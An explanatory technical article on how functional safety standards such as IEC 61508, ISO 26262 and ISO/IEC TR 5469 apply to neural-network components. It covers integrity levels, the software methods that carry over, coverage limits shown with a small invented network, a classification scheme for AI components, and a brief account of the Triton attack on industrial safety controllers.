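# Functional safety standards for machine-learning components, and the information security they require

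## What functional safety and information security require

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. Examples include stopping an escalator when something jams in the steps and shutting down a chemical reactor before its pressure gets too high. Information security is the protection of information, and of the systems that process it, against people who have no right to read, alter or block it. The two disciplines developed separately, with their own standards and ways of rating risk. Both now have to deal with components whose behaviour comes from data, such as a neural network that finds people in a camera image. The older standards were not written for such components.

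### Harm, hazard, risk and safety function

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) general standard for protective systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) repeated the definitions in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on artificial intelligence in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished that report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

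An electric garage door illustrates the basic terms of functional safety. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy door moving under motor power. A hazardous event is one that may end in harm, such as the door coming down while a child stands under it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare crushing injury and a frequent scratch on a car roof can both deserve attention. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk. Some risk always remains under this definition, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable given the current state of the art.

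IEC 61508 recognises an order of preference for reducing risk. Designers first make the machine inherently less dangerous, for instance with a lighter door or a weaker motor, then add guards and protective devices, and finally give the user information. Functional safety belongs to the second step. On the garage door, if something interrupts a light beam across the opening while the door is closing, a controller stops and reverses the motor. This is a safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. It depends on a sensor, a controller and a motor circuit, and fails if any of them fails.

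The door has an obvious safe state, which is to stand still or open, but a car on a motorway can't reach a safe state as easily, because stopping in its lane creates a new hazard. This causes much of the difficulty in automated driving.

### Random and systematic failures

If the door's beam receiver wears out and signals that the opening is clear even when something is in it, that is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict which receiver will fail or when, but a manufacturer can observe thousands of them and estimate a failure rate per hour. If a programmer instead wrote the controller's software so that it ignores the beam over the last thirty centimetres of travel, every door of that model has the defect from the first day. This is a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation.

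When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers concentrated on random failures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, they shifted their focus to systematic failures once software performed more of those functions.

A failure rate is a poor measure for software. Software does not wear out, so whether a defect causes a failure depends on the inputs rather than the software's age. Testing also cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that safety requires. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below one in ten million hours, a tester needs e^(−λT) to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ, or thirty million, failure-free hours. That is more than 3,400 years of operation for a single unit, and any change to the program puts the earlier evidence in doubt.

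Standards therefore prescribe methods. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes IEC 61508 as resting on two principles: a life cycle of engineering practices that find and remove design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of failures. For software, the life cycle usually takes the form of a V. Engineers write safety requirements, derive an architecture from them, then specify and code each unit. They then test the units against their specifications, the integrated parts against the architecture, and the whole against the safety requirements. The methods are stricter when more depends on the function. Concluding that software is dependable enough because the team followed these methods is an engineering judgement with a long record of use, rather than a measurement.

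### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades how dependable a safety function must be by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, so one that only makes a garage door stop does not count.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, for one unit |
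|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The times seem less excessive for a whole fleet. Ten thousand units running day and night, each at 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, will have one dangerous failure about every six weeks on average.

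The band applies to the complete function. Engineers add up the rates of the parts in the chain, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains, and the total must stay below the limit. For example, a sensor at 2 × 10⁻⁷, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a motor relay at 8 × 10⁻⁷ (invented figures) each fall within the SIL 2 band, but their sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the function reaches only SIL 1.

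Some safety functions rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown that a plant needs once in ten years. The useful measure for these functions is the probability that they fail when called upon. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains how to derive the required probability from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events. With 0.1 demands a year and a failure probability of 0.01 per demand, the hazardous event occurs on average 0.001 times a year.

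These numbers cover random hardware failures. A SIL 3 function also needs a development process that meets the SIL 3 requirements against systematic failures, even if its hardware is excellent.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicle electronics, has its own scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A team determines the level through a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which it lists hazards, rates their risk and sets safety requirements. The team rates each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event would matter (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard's table for combining these ratings gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total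 of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Steering that pulls to one side by itself at motorway speed would typically score S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If most drivers could easily correct the pull, it would score C1 instead of C3, which gives ASIL B. ISO 26262 also sets targets for hardware failure rates, below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C and B. However, the two scales have no official conversion.

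### The family of standards

The IEC classes IEC 61508 as a basic safety publication. Committees use it as the foundation for standards in particular industries, and engineers apply it directly where no such standard exists. Its seven parts cover general requirements, hardware, software, definitions and, in the last three, guidance and techniques. The draft scope of the next edition, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, excludes hazards from the protective equipment itself, such as electric shock, and lets each sector decide which SIL its risks require. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists third editions of all seven parts as work in progress. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation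 but gives the overview in a personal capacity.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Two standards with overlapping scope cover machinery. IEC 62061 stays close to IEC 61508 and uses its safety integrity levels (SILs), up to SIL 3. ISO 13849, which has traditionally also covered hydraulic and pneumatic controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. ISO and the IEC sell most of these documents, so public discussion often relies on previews, committee pages and scholarly accounts.

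### What information security protects

The usual definition of information security includes three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that it is there when needed. In a networked garage door, the opening code should stay confidential, the controller's program must not be altered without authority, and the controller must be available to react to the beam. Belliardi ranks availability first in industrial automation. For a safety function, integrity matters at least as much, because a controller running an altered program can be available yet provide no protection.

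Safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao (2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in *此安全非彼安全*, a bilingual essay on the Chinese word that covers both safety and security. Zhao grants that this is not a complete definition, but it explains why the analyses start in different places. A safety engineer starts from hazards and works out which failures could lead to them. A security engineer starts from assets, the things worth protecting, and looks for people who might attack them and vulnerabilities those people could use.

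More fundamentally, the failure rates used in functional safety don't apply to deliberate attacks. Two independent safety channels that each fail with probability 0.001 fail together with probability 0.000001, provided that chance is the only cause. But if both run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can disable both. The calculation for the emergency shutdown also multiplied the probability of a rare demand by that of a rare failure, and the product was small because the two seldom coincide by chance. An attacker can make them coincide by disabling the shutdown first and then provoking the emergency.

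Security analysts therefore estimate how feasible an attack is from the knowledge, time, equipment and access it requires, and combine that with its impact. These estimates soon become outdated, because an attack that needed a specialist may be possible for anyone who can download a tool once somebody publishes one. The industrial security series IEC 62443 bases its security levels on the means and motivation of the attacker a system should withstand, and does not use failure rates.

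The two kinds of argument still depend on each other. In Zhao's example, a vehicle's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe enough) claims a countermeasure for every hazard the team identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates can change a threshold in the perception system. The hazard analysis contained no errors, but its conclusion no longer holds. IEC 61508 leaves most protection against such attacks to security standards, though its draft third edition requires analysts to consider malicious actions among the hazards.

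### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used these controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, to shut its process down in an emergency. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) places the plant in Saudi Arabia and calls the malware, Triton, the first to target such a safety system. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system and gained complete remote control of it.

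A US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the attackers wanted the system to run unsafely while appearing normal. The plan failed because the malware had bugs. The controllers detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state, twice according to the indictment. The plant's support staff did not at first recognise an attack, and security specialists came in only after repeated failures. Jeffries and colleagues fault the plant for poorly separating the safety network and for leaving the controllers open to reprogramming. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of the institute's employees, though the charges are allegations.

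Even a perfectly accurate failure rate for the Triconex hardware would not have helped the operator predict any of this. The controllers' fail-safe design did help, but only because the malware was faulty, and Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capabilities in test environments. Unlike worn relays, attackers can also study how a plant responds to a failure. The FBI reports that after the August attack the intruders broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

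### How a learned component comes about

A learned component is one whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data. Suppose the manufacturer of the garage door replaces the light beam with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The developers first collect training data, perhaps a hundred thousand images of garage entrances, and people label each one "person" or "no person". The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the brightness values of an image.

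Training sets the parameters, which start as random numbers, so the first scores are useless. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, averaged over a batch of images. The training program computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce that average, then shifts all of them slightly. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L the average loss, ∇L its slope and η the step size. After many thousands of repetitions, the developers stop, freeze the parameters and test the network on images kept out of training.

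Using the frozen network on new images is called inference. The door reverses when the score is above a set threshold, such as 0.3. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more needless reversals.

Engineers who train a network to detect people never write down what a person looks like. Mohseni and colleagues see this lack of a specification as a source of danger because the model may learn something other than what its designers intended. If nearly all the training images of children were taken on sunny afternoons, the network may miss a child at dusk, and a reviewer will find no faulty line of code. More data does not always fix this. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that further observations of common cases can steer a model away from rare ones that are just as real. Mohseni and colleagues also distinguish the error rate on test data from the rate in operation, which can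 be higher because the world contains situations that the test set lacks.

Such errors share features of both kinds of failure. With frozen parameters and ordinary software, the same image gets the same score every time, so a miss has a fixed cause and resembles a systematic failure. But developers expect some misses even from a network built exactly as planned, and they can state the rate only as a statistic. Standards for automated driving treat this as a performance insufficiency, a hazardous limitation of a function that has no fault. The processor and memory that run the network fail at random like any other hardware, and the established hardware methods still apply to them.

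If a component's training ends before use, the installed network is the same one that was tested. If the component keeps adjusting its parameters in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers verified, which undermines the evidence for its safety, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Anyone who can influence what the camera sees also gains some influence over the parameters. Developers can instead collect images in the field, retrain at the factory and release a new version after fresh tests, so that the evidence still applies to the product in use. However, Belliardi points out that it may not be possible to patch one part of such a system without retraining the model, and retraining can change its behaviour in places that worked before.

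### Four kinds of document

Much of the guidance on learned components has a lower status than IEC 61508. An International Standard contains requirements that a product or process can meet. Its approval requires support from at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A technical specification also contains requirements, but the committee publishes it while the subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need with less consensus, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years. A technical report provides information but contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with one.

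Subjects often move from a lower kind of document to a higher one. Mohseni and colleagues worked with ISO/PAS 21448, the publicly available specification on performance limits in driving functions, which ISO issued as a full standard in 2022. In the IEC 62443 series, Belliardi lists a technical specification on patch management that will replace a technical report, and an International Standard on security evaluation that will replace a technical specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report. India adopted it as an Indian Standard without changing the text, which remains guidance. A manufacturer has to follow a document of any of the four kinds only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

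## The software methods of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 applied to a neural network

Under both standards, the argument that software is safe depends on prescribed methods. If one of those methods achieves nothing on a neural network, the team has to fill the gap in the argument with something else. Two groups have gone through the methods one by one to see which still work. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada assessed Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. ISO and the IEC did the same for IEC 61508-3, the software part of the older standard, in an annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469.

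### The assessment of ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists its methods in tables, with a degree of recommendation for each ASIL. For example, graceful degradation, which keeps a system's most important functions running when something fails, is highly recommended at ASIL C and D and recommended at A and B.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software methods in the standard. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual software units and would connect the units with ordinary programs, so they concentrated on the 34 methods that concern units. Some of these work on a trained model unchanged. Most of those are black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, such as testing at boundary values. Fault injection also works, because an engineer can break links in a network or change its weights at random and observe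 the effect. Other methods need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read the code together, but they would learn very little from reading a list of weights. The remaining methods, such as the rule against using the same variable name twice, do not apply to a trained model.

About 14 of the 34 unit-level methods (40 per cent) were in this last group. Many highly recommended methods applied directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the safety risk is smaller.

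The follow-up report by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, covers every requirement in Part 6 and traces the difficulties to two causes. Nobody can write a complete specification for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, and people cannot read a trained network the way they read code. To estimate how much each cause matters, the report gives a score for each ASIL, a:

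S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. If a table has two highly recommended methods and two recommended ones, and one of each remains usable, the score is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5.

Averaged over the four ASILs, a readable component without a specification scores 0.50 for verification (checking a design or program against its specification) and 0.52 for testing. An unreadable component with a specification scores 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A network that detects pedestrians is unreadable and lacks a specification, a combination for which the report gives no score. Its verification score can hardly exceed 0.26, and its testing score should be about 0.5, since almost no testing method depends on reading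 the model.

These scores count expert judgements and do not measure how many defects each method finds. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, similarly object that the 2017 paper did not examine how well the methods deal with the new kinds of failure. They also cite it as finding that 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit-level methods are usable directly or after adaptation, but the 2017 paper's text implies about 60 per cent.

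Practitioners were more pessimistic than either figure suggests. Borg, Englund and colleagues held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They considered source code review and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable. This pessimism is compatible with the figures, because counting methods gives a naming convention about the same weight as a code review, although an assessor relies far more on the review.

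This analysis is now partly out of date, because the Waterloo researchers used the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, and ISO published a second edition in December 2018. Radlak and colleagues wrote later and still found that the standard did not cover what is specific to machine learning, such as requirements for data sets.

### Which methods carry over

Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, contains nineteen tables that follow those of IEC 61508-3 and comment on each method. Most comments are some version of "applicable to AI technology elements as well". The annex is about elements that can already meet existing standards (the report's Class I), so these comments are less encouraging than they sound. Where ISO and the IEC have reservations, they usually distinguish the model itself from software that doesn't depend on the use case, such as a matrix multiplication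 library.

A neural network's inference code consists of loops that multiply, add and compare numbers. Engineers can specify exactly what it must compute, review it line by line and test it against a reference calculation. The same code can run a network that detects pedestrians or one that detects cracks in a weld, because what is specific to each task is in the parameters.

| Method | ISO 26262, according to Salay and Czarnecki | IEC 61508-3, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text |
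|---|---|---|
| Testing at boundary values | Applies, given a partial specification | Applies |
| Codes that protect data against errors | Apply | Apply |
| Walk-throughs and inspections | Need a model that people can read | Apply to libraries and model code, but reveal less than usual |
| Statement and branch coverage | Not directly, but similar measures exist | Apply to the code, but covering the inputs is difficult |
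| Coding rules | Mostly do not apply | Apply to libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Formal verification | Possible for a partial specification | Hardly possible for the whole system |
| Complete safety requirements | Not achievable for perception | Difficult in some cases |

Configuration management, which records which versions make up a product, applies in full to a neural network. For a learned component, it should also cover the parameters, training data and labels, since the code alone does not determine how the component behaves. The IEC 61508-3 methods for modifications, including impact analysis and repeat testing, also apply. ISO and the IEC add that a team should plan for changes during development, for instance by deciding in advance what to do if the model needs an update.

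The running time of a plain feed-forward network is easier to establish than that of most programs, because the network performs the same number of operations for every image. Annex A therefore accepts worst-case timing analysis and guaranteed cycle times without reservation.

ISO and the IEC consider it difficult to require certified tools for training, which usually depends on off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow. For inference, they point to TensorRT, which they describe as certified and which converts a trained model into a form that runs on the target hardware. A team can check such a conversion by running the same images through the original and converted networks and comparing the outputs. This is much the same as back-to-back testing, in which engineers compare a model with the code derived from it. Salay and Czarnecki's judgment that back-to-back testing is inapplicable to machine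 learning therefore seems too strict.

### The pedestrian in a wheelchair

Part 6 of ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each design step against them. A requirement such as "detect all pedestrians within ten metres" is hard to specify completely because it is hard to define a pedestrian.

Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the problem with two conditions. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient, but a person in a wheelchair does not meet it, nor does someone who is missing an arm or whose head is hidden behind a sign. A necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. The wheelchair user meets it, but so do dogs, bins and parked motorcycles. The two conditions settle some cases,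 but many objects meet only the necessary one, and for those the network has to rely on examples.

The ISO and IEC annex has the same example. In its first table, a comment on tracing system requirements to software requirements raises the question of how anyone could define every possible case of a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair.

Adding wheelchair users to the definition would cover that case, but the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Writing the sufficient condition in symbolic logic does not solve the problem either, because the formula refers to legs, arms and heads, which are as hard to define in terms of pixels as pedestrians are. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

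A set of training images is a poor substitute for a specification because it is finite, while a specification applies to every possible input. The report therefore recommends writing down whatever partial specification is available. This can include necessary and sufficient conditions, as well as invariants, which are changes to the input that should leave the answer unchanged. If F is the detector, I an image and g a change such as adding snow or moving the image one pixel to the right, the requirement is F(g(I)) = F(I). Engineers can use such rules to generate training images, test the finished network and check its answers during operation.

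ISO and the IEC mention another approach, taken from standards for protective sensors such as IEC 61496. These standards define person detection in measurable terms, for example by requiring that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a given tolerance. The requirement is the same whether the sensor's software is programmed or learned. This approach suits a machine that can stop for any object of a certain size, but it is less useful for a car, which may need to know that an object is a person to predict how it will move.

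### Full code coverage and a missed person

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These measures are useful because different behaviours in a hand-written program usually come from different code. If a programmer writes a special branch for wheelchair users and no test includes a wheelchair user, the coverage report will show that the branch never ran.

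A small invented network shows why this doesn't work for learned behaviour. Its images consist of three pixels, one above the other. Each pixel is 1 if an object covers it and 0 if not. From the top, middle and bottom pixels x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network computes two intermediate values, called hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the program reports a person if y is above 0.5. The code needs a loop to compute each sum, an if-statement to replace negative sums with zero, a second loop to compute y, and a second if-statement to choose between "person" and "no person".

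A standing adult covers all three pixels. The sums are 1 and 0, y is 1, and the program correctly reports a person. With an empty image, the sums are −2 and 0, y is 0, and the program correctly reports no person. These two images execute every statement and produce both outcomes of both decisions. Since each decision has only one condition, they also achieve full MC/DC. But a wheelchair user covers only the middle and bottom pixels, so y is −1 and the program reports no person.

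The following table compares this network (A) with a second one (B), in which the weight of h₂ in the output is +1 instead of −1.

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | Network A: y = h₁ − h₂ | Network B: y = h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, person | 1, person |
| Empty (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, no person | 0, no person |
| Wheelchair user (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1, no person | 1, person |
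| Low box (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1, no person | 1, person |

Both networks run the same code and give the same answers for the first two images, but only one detects the wheelchair user. They differ in a single number, which no measure of code coverage takes into account.

In ordinary floating-point format, the two networks differ by only one stored bit, the sign of that weight. A memory fault could therefore turn network B into network A without affecting either of the first two tests. An error-detecting code on the parameters would detect the fault, but it would not help if the manufacturer had shipped network A.

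Salay and Czarnecki mention coverage measures designed for networks, such as neuron coverage, which counts how many hidden units the tests activate. Neither of the first two images activates h₂, so a tester would look for one that does and might choose the low box. Network A then passes all three tests, with complete statement, branch, MC/DC and neuron coverage, but still misses the wheelchair user. Network B fails the box test, so the tester would reject it even though it detects the wheelchair user. The tester can use neuron coverage to find an untested part of the network, but not to find which situations that part affects.

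This network has only eight possible input images, so a tester could try them all. For a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. The Bureau of Indian Standards text acknowledges that adequate coverage of the inputs can be difficult. It also says that deep networks typically have no branching statements, so a single image may be enough to execute all the code.

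### Traceability and retraining

Traceability is the record that connects each hazard to a safety requirement, the requirement to a design, and the design to code and tests. In one report, ISO and the IEC rate almost every traceability method in IEC 61508-3 as applicable to AI. They are more cautious in the report's main text, where they explain that the choice of training data and the loss function together replace a specification, so there are no individual statements of behaviour to trace.

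Both assessments can be right if the record traces requirements only as far as the component. A team can link the requirement "detect people in front of the vehicle" to a particular network, a description of its training images and a set of tests. It cannot identify the weights responsible for detecting wheelchair users, because the same weights also affect other cases. In the three-pixel network, changing the sign of one weight corrects the answer for the wheelchair user but introduces an error for the box.

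In conventional software, engineers usually design the measures against different hazards so that they don't interfere, then check each one separately. In a neural network, training images added for one hazard may weaken the response to another, which ISO and the IEC call the non-separability of behaviour. After retraining, a team therefore has to test more than the case it wanted to fix.

### Coding rules, formal proof and stateless design

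Ten of the 34 unit-level methods in Part 6 are design principles for source code, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers. Salay and Czarnecki judged these a poor fit for learned components. The rules help people read a program and notice mistakes, but they do not make a network's numerical weights easier to understand. Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the standard should describe the purpose of each rule, such as greater clarity, and accept any established technique that serves it. According to the 2018 report, no established equivalents existed for networks at the time. ISO and the IEC adapt one rule by replacing the limit on program length with a limit on the number of parameters, nodes or layers, which restricts a network's size but does not necessarily make it readable.

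Formal proof means showing mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. According to Annex A, this is hardly possible for a whole AI application because the executable code is too large. With a neural network, there is also no statement to prove, because no formula defines a pedestrian. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of hidden units, because each unit of the type in the example can be either zero or positive. Two units give at most four combinations, but a hundred can give more than 10³⁰. It is more realistic to prove narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness never makes the network miss the person in a given image. Salay and Czarnecki cite a solver by Katz and colleagues that checks such properties.

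In a stateless design, the output depends only on the current input, which makes a program easier to test. Annex A calls this "not appropriate for AI technology elements" and gives no reason. This judgment makes sense for a network that tracks a person across a series of images, or for one that continues to learn in service, since both need to retain information. It seems too broad for a feed-forward network with fixed parameters, which is already stateless because it processes each image independently.

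### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, reports that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. A team may still use a technique that is not recommended, but it should explain why during safety planning and agree this with the assessor.

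Analog Devices treats the entry as guidance on AI in general, and Radlak and colleagues likewise write that IEC 61508 recommends against AI algorithms. The entry's title suggests that it covers only software that corrects faults while a system is running, which a network that detects people in images does not do. But the narrower reading would not help a manufacturer much, because the network would still have to meet the other requirements for specification, review and testing.

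ISO and the IEC leave the question open in Annex A. They note only that the entry and a neighbouring one on dynamic reconfiguration (changing a system's structure or settings while it runs) are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. They relate the second entry to robots that adjust their own weights as they learn, and distinguish this from regular updates, which the manufacturer controls.

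### The requirements that Salay and Czarnecki proposed

Salay and Czarnecki rewrote three requirements of Part 6 of ISO 26262 for machine learning and added twelve. The first addition would require developers to assess whether they need machine learning, and to use ordinary programming if it can acceptably meet the safety requirement. In the report's example, developers could specify and program the detection of obstacles within ten metres, using lidar or radar, but not the detection of pedestrians. A car that only has to avoid collisions could treat every obstacle as a pedestrian, but this would not be enough if a collision were unavoidable and the car had to choose between two obstacles.

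Where machine learning is necessary, the safety requirements would consist of the strongest partial specification the team can write and requirements for the training and test data. The team would have to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, or justify a less readable one in the safety case. It would also have to show that the features the model uses are causally related to the answer. The average brightness of an image, for example, might correlate with the presence of pedestrians in a particular data set, but it would not be an acceptable basis for detecting them. The team would have to analyse why the network passed or failed a test, since it may give the right answer for the wrong reason. This analysis depends on methods for explaining a network's decisions, which the report describes as a subject of active research.

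The report also recommends surrounding the network with conventional software. One arrangement is a safety envelope, in which a programmed component enforces a simple, conservative rule and the network can choose only among the actions the rule allows. Another uses the network's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This second arrangement fails if the network is wrong with high confidence.

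Radlak and colleagues object that these proposals treat machine learning as a matter for individual software units. They argue that the work has to begin in the concept phase, when a manufacturer defines the vehicle function and its hazards, and continue with monitoring after production starts. Salay and colleagues had limited machine learning to single units because a network that converts camera images directly into steering commands has no separate units to specify and test. Any internal structure that engineers discover in such a network may also change when they retrain it.

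Neither proposal resolves the conflict between Part 6's testing requirements and the errors of a trained network. Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, so every failed test is a defect that engineers must assess. Programmers can correct a known error in ordinary code, but a trained network normally still gets some test images wrong when development is finished. ISO 26262 accepts a small failure rate for hardware but makes no such allowance for software. An allowance for learned components would need statistical evidence about the error rate. Salay and Czarnecki require the maximum acceptable rate to follow from the safety requirements and the ASIL, but they do not derive a figure for any ASIL.

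## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components

The gaps in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 matter more for some products than for others. A neural network that decides when to stop a machine needs much stronger evidence than one that plans the machine's maintenance. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore proposes grading an AI component in two ways. Its AI technology class, from I to III, indicates how far developers can meet existing safety standards. Its usage level, from A1 to D, indicates how directly the component bears on a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example and, as a technical report, does not oblige anyone to use it.

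### Technology classes

Developers can build and review a Class I component entirely with existing functional safety standards. For a Class II component, those standards cover only some of the necessary properties, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For a Class III component, nobody yet knows of methods that reduce the risk enough.

The class depends on how well engineers understand a component, so a component that learns from data can still be Class I. For example, a program might estimate the temperature of a motor as T = a + bI², where I is the current and engineers have fitted a and b to measurements. They can compare both numbers with values calculated from physics and test the formula over its whole range. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can treat a learned model as Class I if they turn what it has learned into validated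 engineering knowledge. A neural network that detects people has too many parameters for this, so it belongs in Class II or III. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software library that multiplies the network's matrices can still be Class I.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is less clear. In Annex B, ISO and the IEC work through two examples, a car and a warehouse robot, and put the networks in both into Class II because methods are available for each desirable property. The methods for specifying the car's data set, for example, are manual curation and active learning, in which a program selects the images that people should label next. The definition of Class II requires the methods to reduce the risk enough, but neither example shows that they do. A manufacturer that followed the examples too literally could reach Class II just by listing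 techniques.

### Usage levels

Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside the safety system, B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only as a development tool, and C and D cover AI outside the safety function. The following table combines the levels with the classes.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
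| A2 | In the safety system, cannot make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
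| C | Outside the safety function, with indirect influence on it | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no influence on it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Yes |

The original table has the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements", in all five Class II cells. It does not specify how the requirements for A1 should differ from those for C. A footnote refers readers to the chapters on risk factors, testing, architecture and processes, from which they have to assemble the set themselves.

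The hazard analysis, not the classification scheme, determines the safety integrity level (SIL). ISO and the IEC state that the necessary level of functional safety is the same with or without AI. For example, a guard that needs SIL 3 still needs it if a neural network replaces its light beam.

At levels A1 to C, the table allows only offline learning, which takes place during development. A component may keep learning in service only at level D. The main text is less strict, advising developers to consider self-modifying systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

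### Three networks on one press

For example, suppose an operator loads a metal press by hand. A camera monitors the space under the press, and a neural network stops the machine when it detects a hand. The network is part of the safety system and its output triggers the stop, so the usage level is A1. The network is Class II at best. The manufacturer would need additional requirements and would have to freeze the network's parameters before delivery.

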